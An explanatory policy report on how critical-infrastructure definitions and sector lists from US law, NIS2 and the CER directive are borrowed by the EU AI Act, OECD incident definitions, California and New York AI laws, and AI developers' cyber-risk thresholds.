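# Critical infrastructure sector lists in definitions of AI hazards

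## What is a critical infrastructure sector list, and what was it made for?

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and systems whose loss would harm a country most, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals and payment systems. Governments trying to protect it generally start from a sector list, which names the parts of the economy and the state that they treat as containing critical infrastructure. The United States recognises sixteen sectors, and the European Union has two overlapping lists, of eighteen and eleven sectors. Officials drew up these lists to decide which agency deals with each industry and which rules each organisation has to meet.

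More recently, people drafting AI laws and developers' safety frameworks have also used these lists. They have to specify the worst harms, and for cyberattacks they often do so by target, treating an attack on "critical infrastructure" as more serious than an attack on something else. The term then takes its meaning from a list or definition written for a different purpose.

### The American definition

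Most American documents use the definition of critical infrastructure that Congress passed in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that meet a consequence test. They must be "so vital" to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these.

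Nearly anything is a system or an asset, so what counts as critical infrastructure depends almost entirely on the consequence test. Congress set no threshold for "debilitating" in deaths, money or days of outage. The test also covers the harm that losing a system or asset would cause, not the severity of an actual event. For example, an intruder who reads a dam operator's office email has attacked the owner of critical infrastructure but has come nowhere near disabling the dam.

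Other clauses of the same statute show what Congress wanted from the definition. They make it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible to the economy, services and security. This policy comes closer to describing severity than anything in the definition does. Congress also set up a national centre, with $20 million for fiscal year 2002, to model how interdependent infrastructure systems behave and how disturbances affect them. The definition contains no sector list. The statute's findings mention telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation, but only as examples of interdependent sectors.

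*Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service survey for members of Congress, describes the definition of critical infrastructure as "asset-centric and consequence oriented". It traces the idea back to the period between the world wars, when American and British military theorists speculated that long-range bombing of an enemy's industry and civilian morale might bring victory with fairly few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the industrial plants whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy. They persistently struggled to find them, and the enemy economy often absorbed the damage even when the bombs hit. President Clinton's 1998 directive applied the same question to defence at home, and covered systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government".

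### Sixteen sectors

President Barack Obama set the present sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors in 2013 in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21). On 30 April 2024, the Biden White House replaced that directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the same sectors. Seven of them cover utilities and networks: energy, dams, nuclear sites and materials, water and wastewater, transportation, communications, and information technology. Another four cover industry and farming: chemicals, critical manufacturing, military suppliers (the "defense industrial base"), and food and agriculture. The other five are healthcare and public health, emergency services, financial services, government services and facilities, and commercial facilities.

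A sector is an administrative grouping. Each has a lead federal agency, called the "sector risk management agency", which assesses the risks to the sector, writes a plan for managing them and works with the companies that own most of the assets. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates this work across the sectors and, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, also directly supports eight of them, including chemicals and dams. Much of the activity is voluntary, including companies joining councils, sharing threat warnings and using free security services. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework for the confidential part of these exchanges, but there were still sixteen sectors in March 2026.

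The list does not rank the sectors or the members within each sector. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes the sectors as covering "wide areas of the economy and government", which is what one would expect of a scheme for dividing work among agencies. To set priorities, the White House directed CISA in NSM-22 to compile a separate list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm. The memorandum also treats criticality as a matter of degree, but gives agencies no standard way to measure it.

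An asset can therefore be in a listed sector and still fail the statutory test. People often overlook this distinction in everyday use, and an issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of increasingly broad use have made the term "critical infrastructure" less useful for setting priorities.

### Two European directives

EU directives are laws that each member state must carry into its own national law. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, known as NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties. *Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, the critical-entities or CER directive, deals with every other kind of hazard, including floods, sabotage and pandemics. Both are dated 14 December 2022.

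| List | Sectors |
|---|---|
| NIS2, Annex I, "sectors of high criticality" (11) | Energy; transport; banking; financial market infrastructures; health; drinking water; waste water; digital infrastructure; business-to-business ICT service management; public administration; space |
| NIS2, Annex II, "other critical sectors" (7) | Postal and courier services; waste management; chemicals; food; manufacturing (medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, vehicles); digital providers (online marketplaces, search engines, social networks); research |
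| CER directive, Annex (11) | Energy; transport; banking; financial market infrastructure; health; drinking water; waste water; digital infrastructure; public administration; space; food |

NIS2 lists types of organisation in two annexes and does not define critical infrastructure. It generally covers an organisation of a listed type if it is at least a medium-sized enterprise, which in EU usage means roughly fifty employees or more. Some organisations are covered whatever their size, including telecoms providers, domain name registries, central government bodies and the sole provider in a country of a service essential to society or the economy. A member state must also include a smaller organisation of a listed type if disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, security or health.

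Organisations within scope are either "essential" or "important". An Annex I organisation that is larger than medium-sized (usually 250 employees or more) is essential, as are several of the special cases. The rest are important. Regulators check on important organisations only after some sign of a breach. National law must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4 per cent for important ones, whichever is higher in each case.

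For most organisations, the annex they fall under and their headcount determine whether NIS2 classes them as essential or important. A large hospital is normally essential and a large carmaker important, whatever an attacker does to either. The classification reflects severity only to a limited degree, in that states can move an organisation up because of what its failure would do. NIS2 has a separate term for events, "large-scale cybersecurity incident", which covers disruption that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. That definition does not mention sectors.

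The CER directive defines critical infrastructure differently from the American statute. Under the directive, it is an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or a part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. A modest piece of equipment can therefore qualify if an essential service depends on it, and nobody has to show that its loss would debilitate a country.

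Member states narrow the directive's scope mainly by selecting individual organisations, and each had until 17 July 2026 to identify its critical entities by name. To qualify, an organisation must provide an essential service and have its infrastructure in that country, and an incident affecting it must be capable of having "significant disruptive effects". Governments judge significance by the number of users, the dependence of other sectors, the degree and duration of the harm, market share, the area affected and the availability of alternatives. The directive sets no numerical cut-offs for these factors, though states may apply their own. Every critical entity counts as an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

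In July 2026 the NIS2 text in force was still the December 2022 version with one corrigendum, but amendments are under discussion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 20 January, would generally classify as "important" those companies in a new "small mid-cap" class that would now be "essential". It would also exclude electricity producers with a total capacity of 1 megawatt or less. Heise's *Cybersecurity*, a report from the German technology news site, describes an earlier dispute over whether even a small solar installation could bring its owner within the directive. ISC2 (2026), a professional body for cybersecurity specialists, expected in June that talks on the companion Cybersecurity Act would run into the second half of 2027. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records a position of 21 October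 on a different package, which would simplify data, privacy and cyber reporting rules.

The amendment of the CER directive is further along. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains a text, agreed with Parliament's negotiators in June, that adds definitions of company sizes but does not change the definitions of "critical infrastructure" and "essential service". The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists the package among the files members voted on in November.

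### Sector, entity, asset and function

These laws apply to different kinds of things, and the phrase "critical infrastructure" can refer to any of them. For example, energy is a sector, a regional electricity utility is an entity, one of the utility's substations is an asset, and the supply of electricity to homes and factories is a function, close to what the CER directive calls an essential service. The American statute is about assets and systems, NSM-22 organises federal work by sector, and NIS2 places its duties on entities. Since 2019, CISA has also used a set of 55 "national critical functions", such as generating electricity or supplying water, to analyse risks that run across sectors.

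An attack on the energy sector can affect an entity, an asset or a function. If criminals encrypt an electric utility's billing records, they have attacked an entity, but the lights stay on. If they open the breakers at a substation, they put an asset out of action, but customers may notice little where operators can bring power in by another route. The function, supplying electricity, fails when attackers disable a substation that has no substitute, or enough substations at once.

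How critical the substation is therefore depends on the network around it. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift in American policy, from protecting individual assets towards keeping functions running, with spare capacity and contingency plans that make any single component matter less. The EU made a similar change. Its 2008 directive covered specific energy and transport infrastructure of cross-border importance. After a 2019 evaluation found that protecting individual assets was not enough, legislators replaced it with the CER directive.

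### Why an author of an AI document might borrow a list

A hazard definition is the passage in an AI law, standard or company framework that sets out which harms, or which model capabilities leading to them, count as dangerous. Many hazard definitions have severity tiers, where each higher tier covers worse outcomes and triggers stricter duties. For example, a hypothetical framework might require extra monitoring of any model that helps an amateur break into company networks, and forbid the release of one that helps an amateur attack critical infrastructure. The upper tier is useful only if it excludes a good share of the cases in the lower tier. Otherwise the developer faces the strictest duties in nearly every case, or learns to take them less seriously.

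Drafting such a line from scratch is hard. The harm from a cyberattack depends on what the attackers reach, how long the outage lasts and what else relies on the victim, and few drafters can work that out in advance. When federal officials asked American state governments to nominate critical assets, some answered that they lacked the expertise to model the consequences of failure. Looking up a sector on an official public list takes a minute, and a company's lawyers and engineers can consult the same page.

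The 2001 definition also has the advantage of being familiar. Congress often incorporates it by reference in later laws, and the Congressional Research Service credits this wide use with giving agencies a common reference point and private companies some predictability. An author who adopts established wording probably has less to justify than one who proposes a new threshold for deaths or financial losses.

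A definition that cites the 2001 statute adopts its consequence test, including the vague term "debilitating", while one that cites the sixteen sectors or the NIS2 annexes adopts only a test of sector membership. Ransomware at a suburban dental practice falls well short of the statutory test, but the practice belongs to the healthcare sector, so a definition built on sectors would place the attack in the top tier.

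## Which laws and official AI documents borrow these lists?

AI laws and guidelines handle the term "critical infrastructure" in four ways. Some cite an existing statute, directive or sector list, as the EU's AI Act does. Others copy the American consequence test into their own text, usually with small changes, as California's vetoed bill SB 1047 did. Others, including the OECD's definitions of AI incidents, use the phrase without defining it. A few, such as California's SB 53, avoid the phrase and describe the worst outcomes by deaths, injuries and financial damage.

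The phrase also serves different purposes in different documents. It can shorten a reporting deadline, determine which AI products must pass safety checks before sale, or only identify the audience for some advice.

### Two meanings in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Article 3, point 62 of the Act adopts the CER directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets and systems that an essential service needs.

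Governments narrow the directive's scope by selecting individual organisations, but the reference does not include that procedure. As point 62 is worded, a pumping station counts as critical infrastructure if a town's water supply depends on it, even if the government has not identified the water company as a critical entity.

The definition matters most for point 49, which sets out what a "serious incident" is. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of four outcomes:

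- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The term "critical infrastructure" covers quite ordinary equipment, so only the words "serious and irreversible" limit the second outcome to severe events. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes most outages. If a faulty AI controller blacks out a region for three days and engineers then restore the supply, the disruption was reversible, however much it cost. The blackout would still be a serious incident if it killed people or seriously damaged property. The infrastructure clause itself seems to fit only rarer cases, such as the physical destruction of a plant or the loss of operating records that nobody can rebuild. It is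 unclear how the clause applies to a wrecked transformer that the operator can replace within a year.

Elsewhere in the Act, the same phrase has a much narrower meaning. Annex III lists uses of AI that count as "high-risk", so their providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and other matters. Point 2 covers critical infrastructure, but only "safety components" in a few industries. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists these industries as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For critical digital infrastructure, legislators again pointed to the CER directive, but only to one sector in its annex.

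Point 2 of Annex III leaves out banking, financial markets, health, public administration, space and food, which are all sectors in the CER annex. It also leaves out railways, ports and airports, although EU product law separately covers some of the AI in trains and aircraft. The systems that point 2 does cover can be fairly mundane. In its online help for companies, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That system is high-risk because it directly protects the building and the people in it.

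Point 2 is also about AI that operators use to run infrastructure. A chatbot that helps a criminal break into a power company is not a safety component of the power grid, so point 2 does not make it high-risk. In 2026, lawmakers further narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that serves solely to improve efficiency, performance or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

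### Two days for infrastructure, ten for a death

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incidents happened. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than a deadline that depends on the incident's outcome. The deadlines are almost the same as those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

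| Outcome | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
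| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. Under the code, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

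Providers can have less time to report damage to infrastructure than to report a death. For example, if an AI system that regulates pressure in a gas network fails and the resulting explosion kills a resident, but the rest of the network keeps running, the provider has up to ten days to report it. The provider has only two days if the same failure hurts nobody but permanently ruins a compressor station that a city relies on.

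Article 73 gives no reason for this. Presumably legislators were thinking about urgency. A failure in a power or water network can spread, and other operators may be running the same software, so an authority that hears about it quickly can still limit the damage. If so, the two-day limit is a poor guide to severity, and it does not show that the EU considers a disabled compressor station worse than a death. However, the article requires the general reporting period to "take account of the severity" of the incident, so legislators did not separate urgency from severity entirely.

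Several exceptions narrow the two-day limit. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so if an AI tool that isn't high-risk brings down a stock exchange, its provider has nothing to report under that article, even though the exchange may well be critical infrastructure under point 62. Paragraph 9 removes much of the remaining coverage. Where other EU laws already place equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A similar rule applies to AI in medical devices.

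On 26 September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on reporting serious AI incidents, almost two months after the AI Act's deadline for guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Critical entities in sectors such as energy and water already have to report disruptions of essential services within 24 hours under the CER directive. According to *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman on Mondaq, those sectors need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights.

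The two-day limit may therefore have the least effect in the sectors where a disruption would matter most, although operators there face an even shorter deadline under a different law. But paragraph 9 exempts only providers that have an equivalent duty themselves. A software company that sells control systems to a water utility often has no such duty, and the article's wording would then still require it to report an infrastructure disruption within two days.

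The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 73, the definitions of critical infrastructure and serious incident, or the wording of Annex III. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it appears to cover very little until the classification rules take effect.

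The same regulation makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of many AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of those systems report incidents to the AI Office. Systems covered by point 2 of Annex III are an exception, so a report about an AI safety component in an electricity grid still goes to a national authority, even if the company that made the component also trained the model inside it.

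### The code of practice for general-purpose models

A cyberattack is more likely to involve a general-purpose model, such as those behind popular chatbots and coding agents, than an AI safety component. The AI Act deals with the most capable of these models separately, as models "with systemic risk". Their providers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73, but the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice published in July 2025, gives details. The independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about five to fifteen companies would have these obligations.

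For terms defined in Article 3 of the AI Act, the code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition. "Critical infrastructure" in the code therefore has the CER directive's meaning. To find out whether an incident is subject to the two-day limit, a safety engineer has to follow the definition from the code to the Act to the directive, and then decide whether the damaged system was necessary for an essential service.

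The five-day limit for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" has no equivalent in Article 73, and it applies whatever the victim's sector. Suppose criminals use a model to encrypt a hospital's records, and the hospital recovers after two weeks. The developer would have five days to report the attack. If the attack had destroyed the hospital's systems beyond recovery, the infrastructure clause would shorten the limit to two days. For a serious cyberattack on infrastructure, whether that clause applies depends mostly on whether the disruption is "irreversible".

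The code also mentions critical infrastructure in its list of four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. One of these, "cyber offence", concerns models that enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems, for which the code gives critical infrastructure as an example. The test is the scale and sophistication of the attacks. Under the code's glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum that a term requires. A developer's assessment of cyber offence therefore has to consider attacks on critical systems, a term the glossary does not define, as well as other large-scale sophisticated attacks.

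The same entry in the list explains that a model might enable attacks by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, for example by finding software flaws automatically or writing the code that exploits them. Neither ability depends on the target, so it is hard to describe a model's abilities by the sectors it could attack. A tool that finds flaws in widely used software will usually work against both a power company and a furniture shop.

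Other passages in the code use the phrase more loosely. The code lists "critical sectors or infrastructure" with mental health, privacy and democratic processes as examples of risks to society that developers should consider. It also lists a model's access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as a possible source of risk. The code calls for developers to set systemic risk tiers, but they choose the boundaries between tiers themselves.

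### Harm that has not happened yet

The infrastructure clause in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident applies only when an incident "leads" to disruption. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has gained control of a substation's switches but is still waiting to use them, although a government would surely want to know about this.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem in European and Californian law. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, then tested them on ten incidents and variations of those incidents to see whether each one would have qualified for escalation, and on what evidence. One of the ten, a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which the attackers used AI, qualified immediately because the criteria include a short list of events that call for escalation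 whether or not anyone can yet show harm.

Espionage, even against power companies, would not normally fall under the AI Act's infrastructure clause, because copying files does not interrupt the supply of electricity. The code of practice might still require a developer to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger should not require actual harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the risk and its results. They base this on international health rules, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The argument seems strong for intrusions into power and water systems, because a model developer may be able to see that someone used its model to get in but cannot see what happens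 in the operator's control room.

### The OECD's definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wanted common terms so that governments could compare their records of AI incidents. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) presents the resulting definitions, written after a review of more than thirty existing frameworks, standards and laws. The definitions are not binding, and the paper leaves each country to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

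The OECD distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen. An "AI incident" is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of several harms. An "AI hazard" is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, including a near miss. The attacker waiting inside the substation would probably be a hazard if an AI system was involved in the break-in.

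Each category also has grades of severity, and the part that infrastructure plays changes from one to the next:

| OECD term | What it requires of an infrastructure event |
|---|---|
| AI incident | "Disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure" |
| Serious AI incident | The same, but the disruption must be "serious and irreversible" |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

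In the bottom tier, any disruption of critical infrastructure is enough, so a booking system at a listed hospital that fails for an hour could qualify. In the middle tier, Perset and Aranda add the same two adjectives as the AI Act because they based their wording on the EU's draft. The test for the top tier doesn't mention infrastructure. Its definition of a disaster comes from the United Nations and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, whose staff have to judge whether a community can manage on its own. Like the NIS2 definition of a large-scale cybersecurity incident, it refers to whether an event exceeds the capacity to respond, rather than to which target is hit.

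The paper does not define critical infrastructure. According to its notes, some countries tie the term to critical functions, which often include non-physical systems such as finance and elections. A country that treats elections as critical infrastructure would record interference with a vote as an infrastructure disruption, while another would record it as harm to communities. Both would still count it as an AI incident, so the difference affects how incidents are categorized more than whether they are counted. It could matter more for serious incidents, because interference with a vote might be serious harm to a community without being an irreversible disruption.

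The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a shorter explanation for the public, repeats the core definitions. Leaving the term "critical infrastructure" open probably made it easier for countries with different lists to agree. It also means a company working in several countries cannot tell from the OECD text alone whether it has disrupted critical infrastructure.

### American federal documents

In the United States, federal officials have mostly borrowed these lists by citing them. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the 2001 statute's definition of critical infrastructure and required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of AI in it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

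The order also had a definition of the AI models that worried officials most, which described them as posing a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". This wording repeats the list of national interests at the end of the 2001 consequence test but leaves out the systems and assets. One of the order's examples was a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations against a wide range of targets. A model could therefore meet the definition without anyone identifying a sector it might be used against.

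Dividing the work by sector did not give US agencies a way to tell a grave AI risk from a minor one in their first sector assessments. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the assessments that agencies submitted to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in January 2024. All of them described how organisations in the sector used AI, for example for surveillance, but most did not fully identify the possible risks, including how likely they were. None fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measurement that reflected both how bad an event would be and how probable it was. The agencies had only a short time to complete the assessments.

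In November 2024, DHS published its own guidance, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, the framework proposes voluntary responsibilities for the use of AI in all sixteen sectors and divides them among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector.

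The framework also sorts risks into three categories, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025): attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or deployment of AI systems. The categories describe how things go wrong and do not rank the results by severity. DHS used the sector list for roughly its original purpose, assigning responsibilities, and for that purpose it does little harm that the list covers both dentists and nuclear power stations. But citing the framework as evidence that AI risks are comparably grave in all sixteen sectors would be misleading.

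### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms". One of these was an AI model carrying out, or giving precise instructions for, one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

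The California bill's definition of critical infrastructure closely copied the federal one. It covered assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical or economic security, public health or safety. But the bill referred to effects "in the state", while the federal definition refers to the United States. This set a considerably lower threshold, because the loss of a single aqueduct might be debilitating for California but barely noticeable in Ohio.

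It is hard to find a case that the infrastructure test would have decided. An attack that kills large numbers of people has almost certainly disabled something they depended on. An attacker could cause half a billion dollars of damage without debilitating the state, for example by stealing from a cryptocurrency exchange or wiping the computers of a chain of clothing shops, but the bill had other clauses for such cases, including one for harms of comparable severity. The casualty and damage thresholds mostly determined which attacks qualified, and the term "critical infrastructure" probably served mainly to show readers what sort of attack the drafters had in mind.

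A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which left the phrase out of its definition of the worst outcomes. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature had taken a similar approach when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

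| | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Condition for a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number | At least $500 million | The target is critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | The model acts without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime for a person |

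The two later laws replace the test of what the attacker hit with a test of how much control a human had. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step in an attack on a hospital network and sixty patients died, SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, assuming that sixty deaths count as mass casualties. Under SB 53, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the cyberattack clause would not apply because humans were in control throughout. The definition is still hard to apply without the sector list, because it now depends on judging how much control a human had.

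Numerical thresholds also exclude harmful incidents that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but falls short of both figures in SB 53. They also object that the law counts each incident separately. An attacker who disables thirty small water systems over a year, with modest damage to each, might never reach $1 billion in any one incident, whereas the wording of SB 1047 allowed for a series of attacks. Numerical rules can avoid this problem. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to group computer incidents that share a cause, and use lower thresholds of several kinds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, or losses above €100,000.

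Those figures suit a regulator who wants reports of a few hundred incidents a year, and would be far too low for a tier meant for catastrophes. SB 53's thresholds are closer to that purpose, but they are most useful after an event, when someone can count the deaths and losses. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate those deaths and losses in advance, and may find it easier to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

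## How do AI developers' safety frameworks use "critical infrastructure"?

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Developers use these frameworks to decide whether to train or release a model. The frameworks make little use of the term "critical infrastructure". Of the six leading developers compared below, only Microsoft uses it in its cyber thresholds, and only as an example. OpenAI refers to "critical systems", while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe the attacker's skill, the kind of attack or the amount of harm.

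*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reproduces the cyber thresholds of all six companies as of January 2026. It includes only thresholds on which members broadly agree, so a framework may contain others. At least three of the companies have since published new versions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is at version 2, and Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table uses the new Google and Meta texts, the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Forum's wording for the other three companies, so the Anthropic row predates version 3.0.

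| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Target | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find new, high-value software flaws and automate their exploitation | None named | None stated |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None named | None stated |
| Google | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm | None named | "Severe scale" |
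| Meta | Make damaging attacks easier or cheaper, exploit unknown flaws in popular software automatically, or scale up fraud | Popular software, for one of three outcomes | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" |
| Microsoft (High) | Help low-to-medium-skilled attackers carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Critical infrastructure, as an example | None stated |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | "Hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" | None in the threshold itself |

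### Microsoft's example

Microsoft sorts models into four levels, from Low to Critical. A model reaches High if it gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". The word "including" means that highly disruptive attacks on other targets count too. An attack on a power company that disrupts very little presumably doesn't count. The phrase therefore doesn't change which models reach High, although it may prompt testers to think about power grids and hospitals.

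Microsoft's framework does not use the phrase "critical infrastructure" in defining its top level, Critical. A model is Critical if it gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel and effective attacks on "hardened" (well-defended) targets. The difference between High and Critical depends on the attacker's skill and the target's defences, not on whether the target is critical infrastructure.

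The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term when it describes threat modelling, in which a company works out how someone could misuse its model. Companies typically start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and then look for the steps at which an attacker would most need help. A loose term does little harm here because the exercise only needs a few realistic scenarios to test, so nobody has to decide whether a particular dental practice or reservoir counts.

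### Severity without a named target

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, included a cyber threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting "critical national infrastructure". The phrase was gone from the cyber threshold by version 3.0, in September 2025, and it appears nowhere in version 3.1, which Google published on 17 April 2026.

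A model now reaches Google's only cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, and "expected" usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model could therefore reach the threshold by making one enormous attack slightly more likely, or perhaps by making a very large number of smaller attacks much more likely. The Forum says the industry has not resolved the related question of how to treat help that adds up across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do great damage.

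Google does not define "severe". In version 3.1 it added a lower threshold, for harm that is "significant but not severe", to its coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not to its coverage of cyberattacks. Whether a model needs the framework's cyber safeguards therefore depends largely on how Google interprets the word. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

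The advantage of dropping the infrastructure example is that nobody can now argue that a model is dangerous merely because it could help someone attack a company in a listed sector. But the example was the only concrete indication of what Google meant by a severe attack, and Google did not replace it with a figure.

Meta has moved in the same direction. In the version the Forum reproduced, the first of Meta's three cyber outcomes was the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, regardless of how much harm it caused. In version 2, all three outcomes require "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and the scenario for the first involves a target with security typical for its kind.

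The second change matters for infrastructure. A model that could break into small water utilities with old software and few security staff, but not into a well-run corporate network, would have fallen short of Meta's earlier first outcome. Under version 2, it could qualify if the attacks caused enough harm.

Meta puts no numbers on either kind of harm, so it is unclear how much is enough. Its examples include holding a single company to ransom or stealing most of a company's valuable intellectual property, so the bar for "significant financial loss" might be fairly low. But Meta includes an outcome in the framework only if its effects would be large-scale and devastating, which implies a much higher bar.

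Measuring harm by casualties and financial loss also leaves out some of what people usually fear from attacks on infrastructure. If an attack cut off a town's water for three days, but tankers arrived in time to prevent any deaths, the financial loss might be modest. A definition based on critical infrastructure would probably cover the attack, while Meta's might not. Some would consider that a gap, but it is arguably the right result for a tier meant for catastrophes.

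### Agreement about attackers, not targets

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' cyber thresholds typically include variations on two abilities: helping people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from start to finish without human involvement. Neither description specifies the target of the attack.

Most companies define danger by a model's abilities, and the Forum's comparison of different types of threshold suggests why. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. A company could instead set a maximum acceptable level of risk, which is what everyone ultimately cares about, but risk is very hard to estimate. It could also describe harmful outcomes and ask how much the model would contribute to them, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. Testers can find out within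 days whether a model can exploit a flaw in a web browser, but they cannot easily find out whether someone would use that exploit to cause a blackout.

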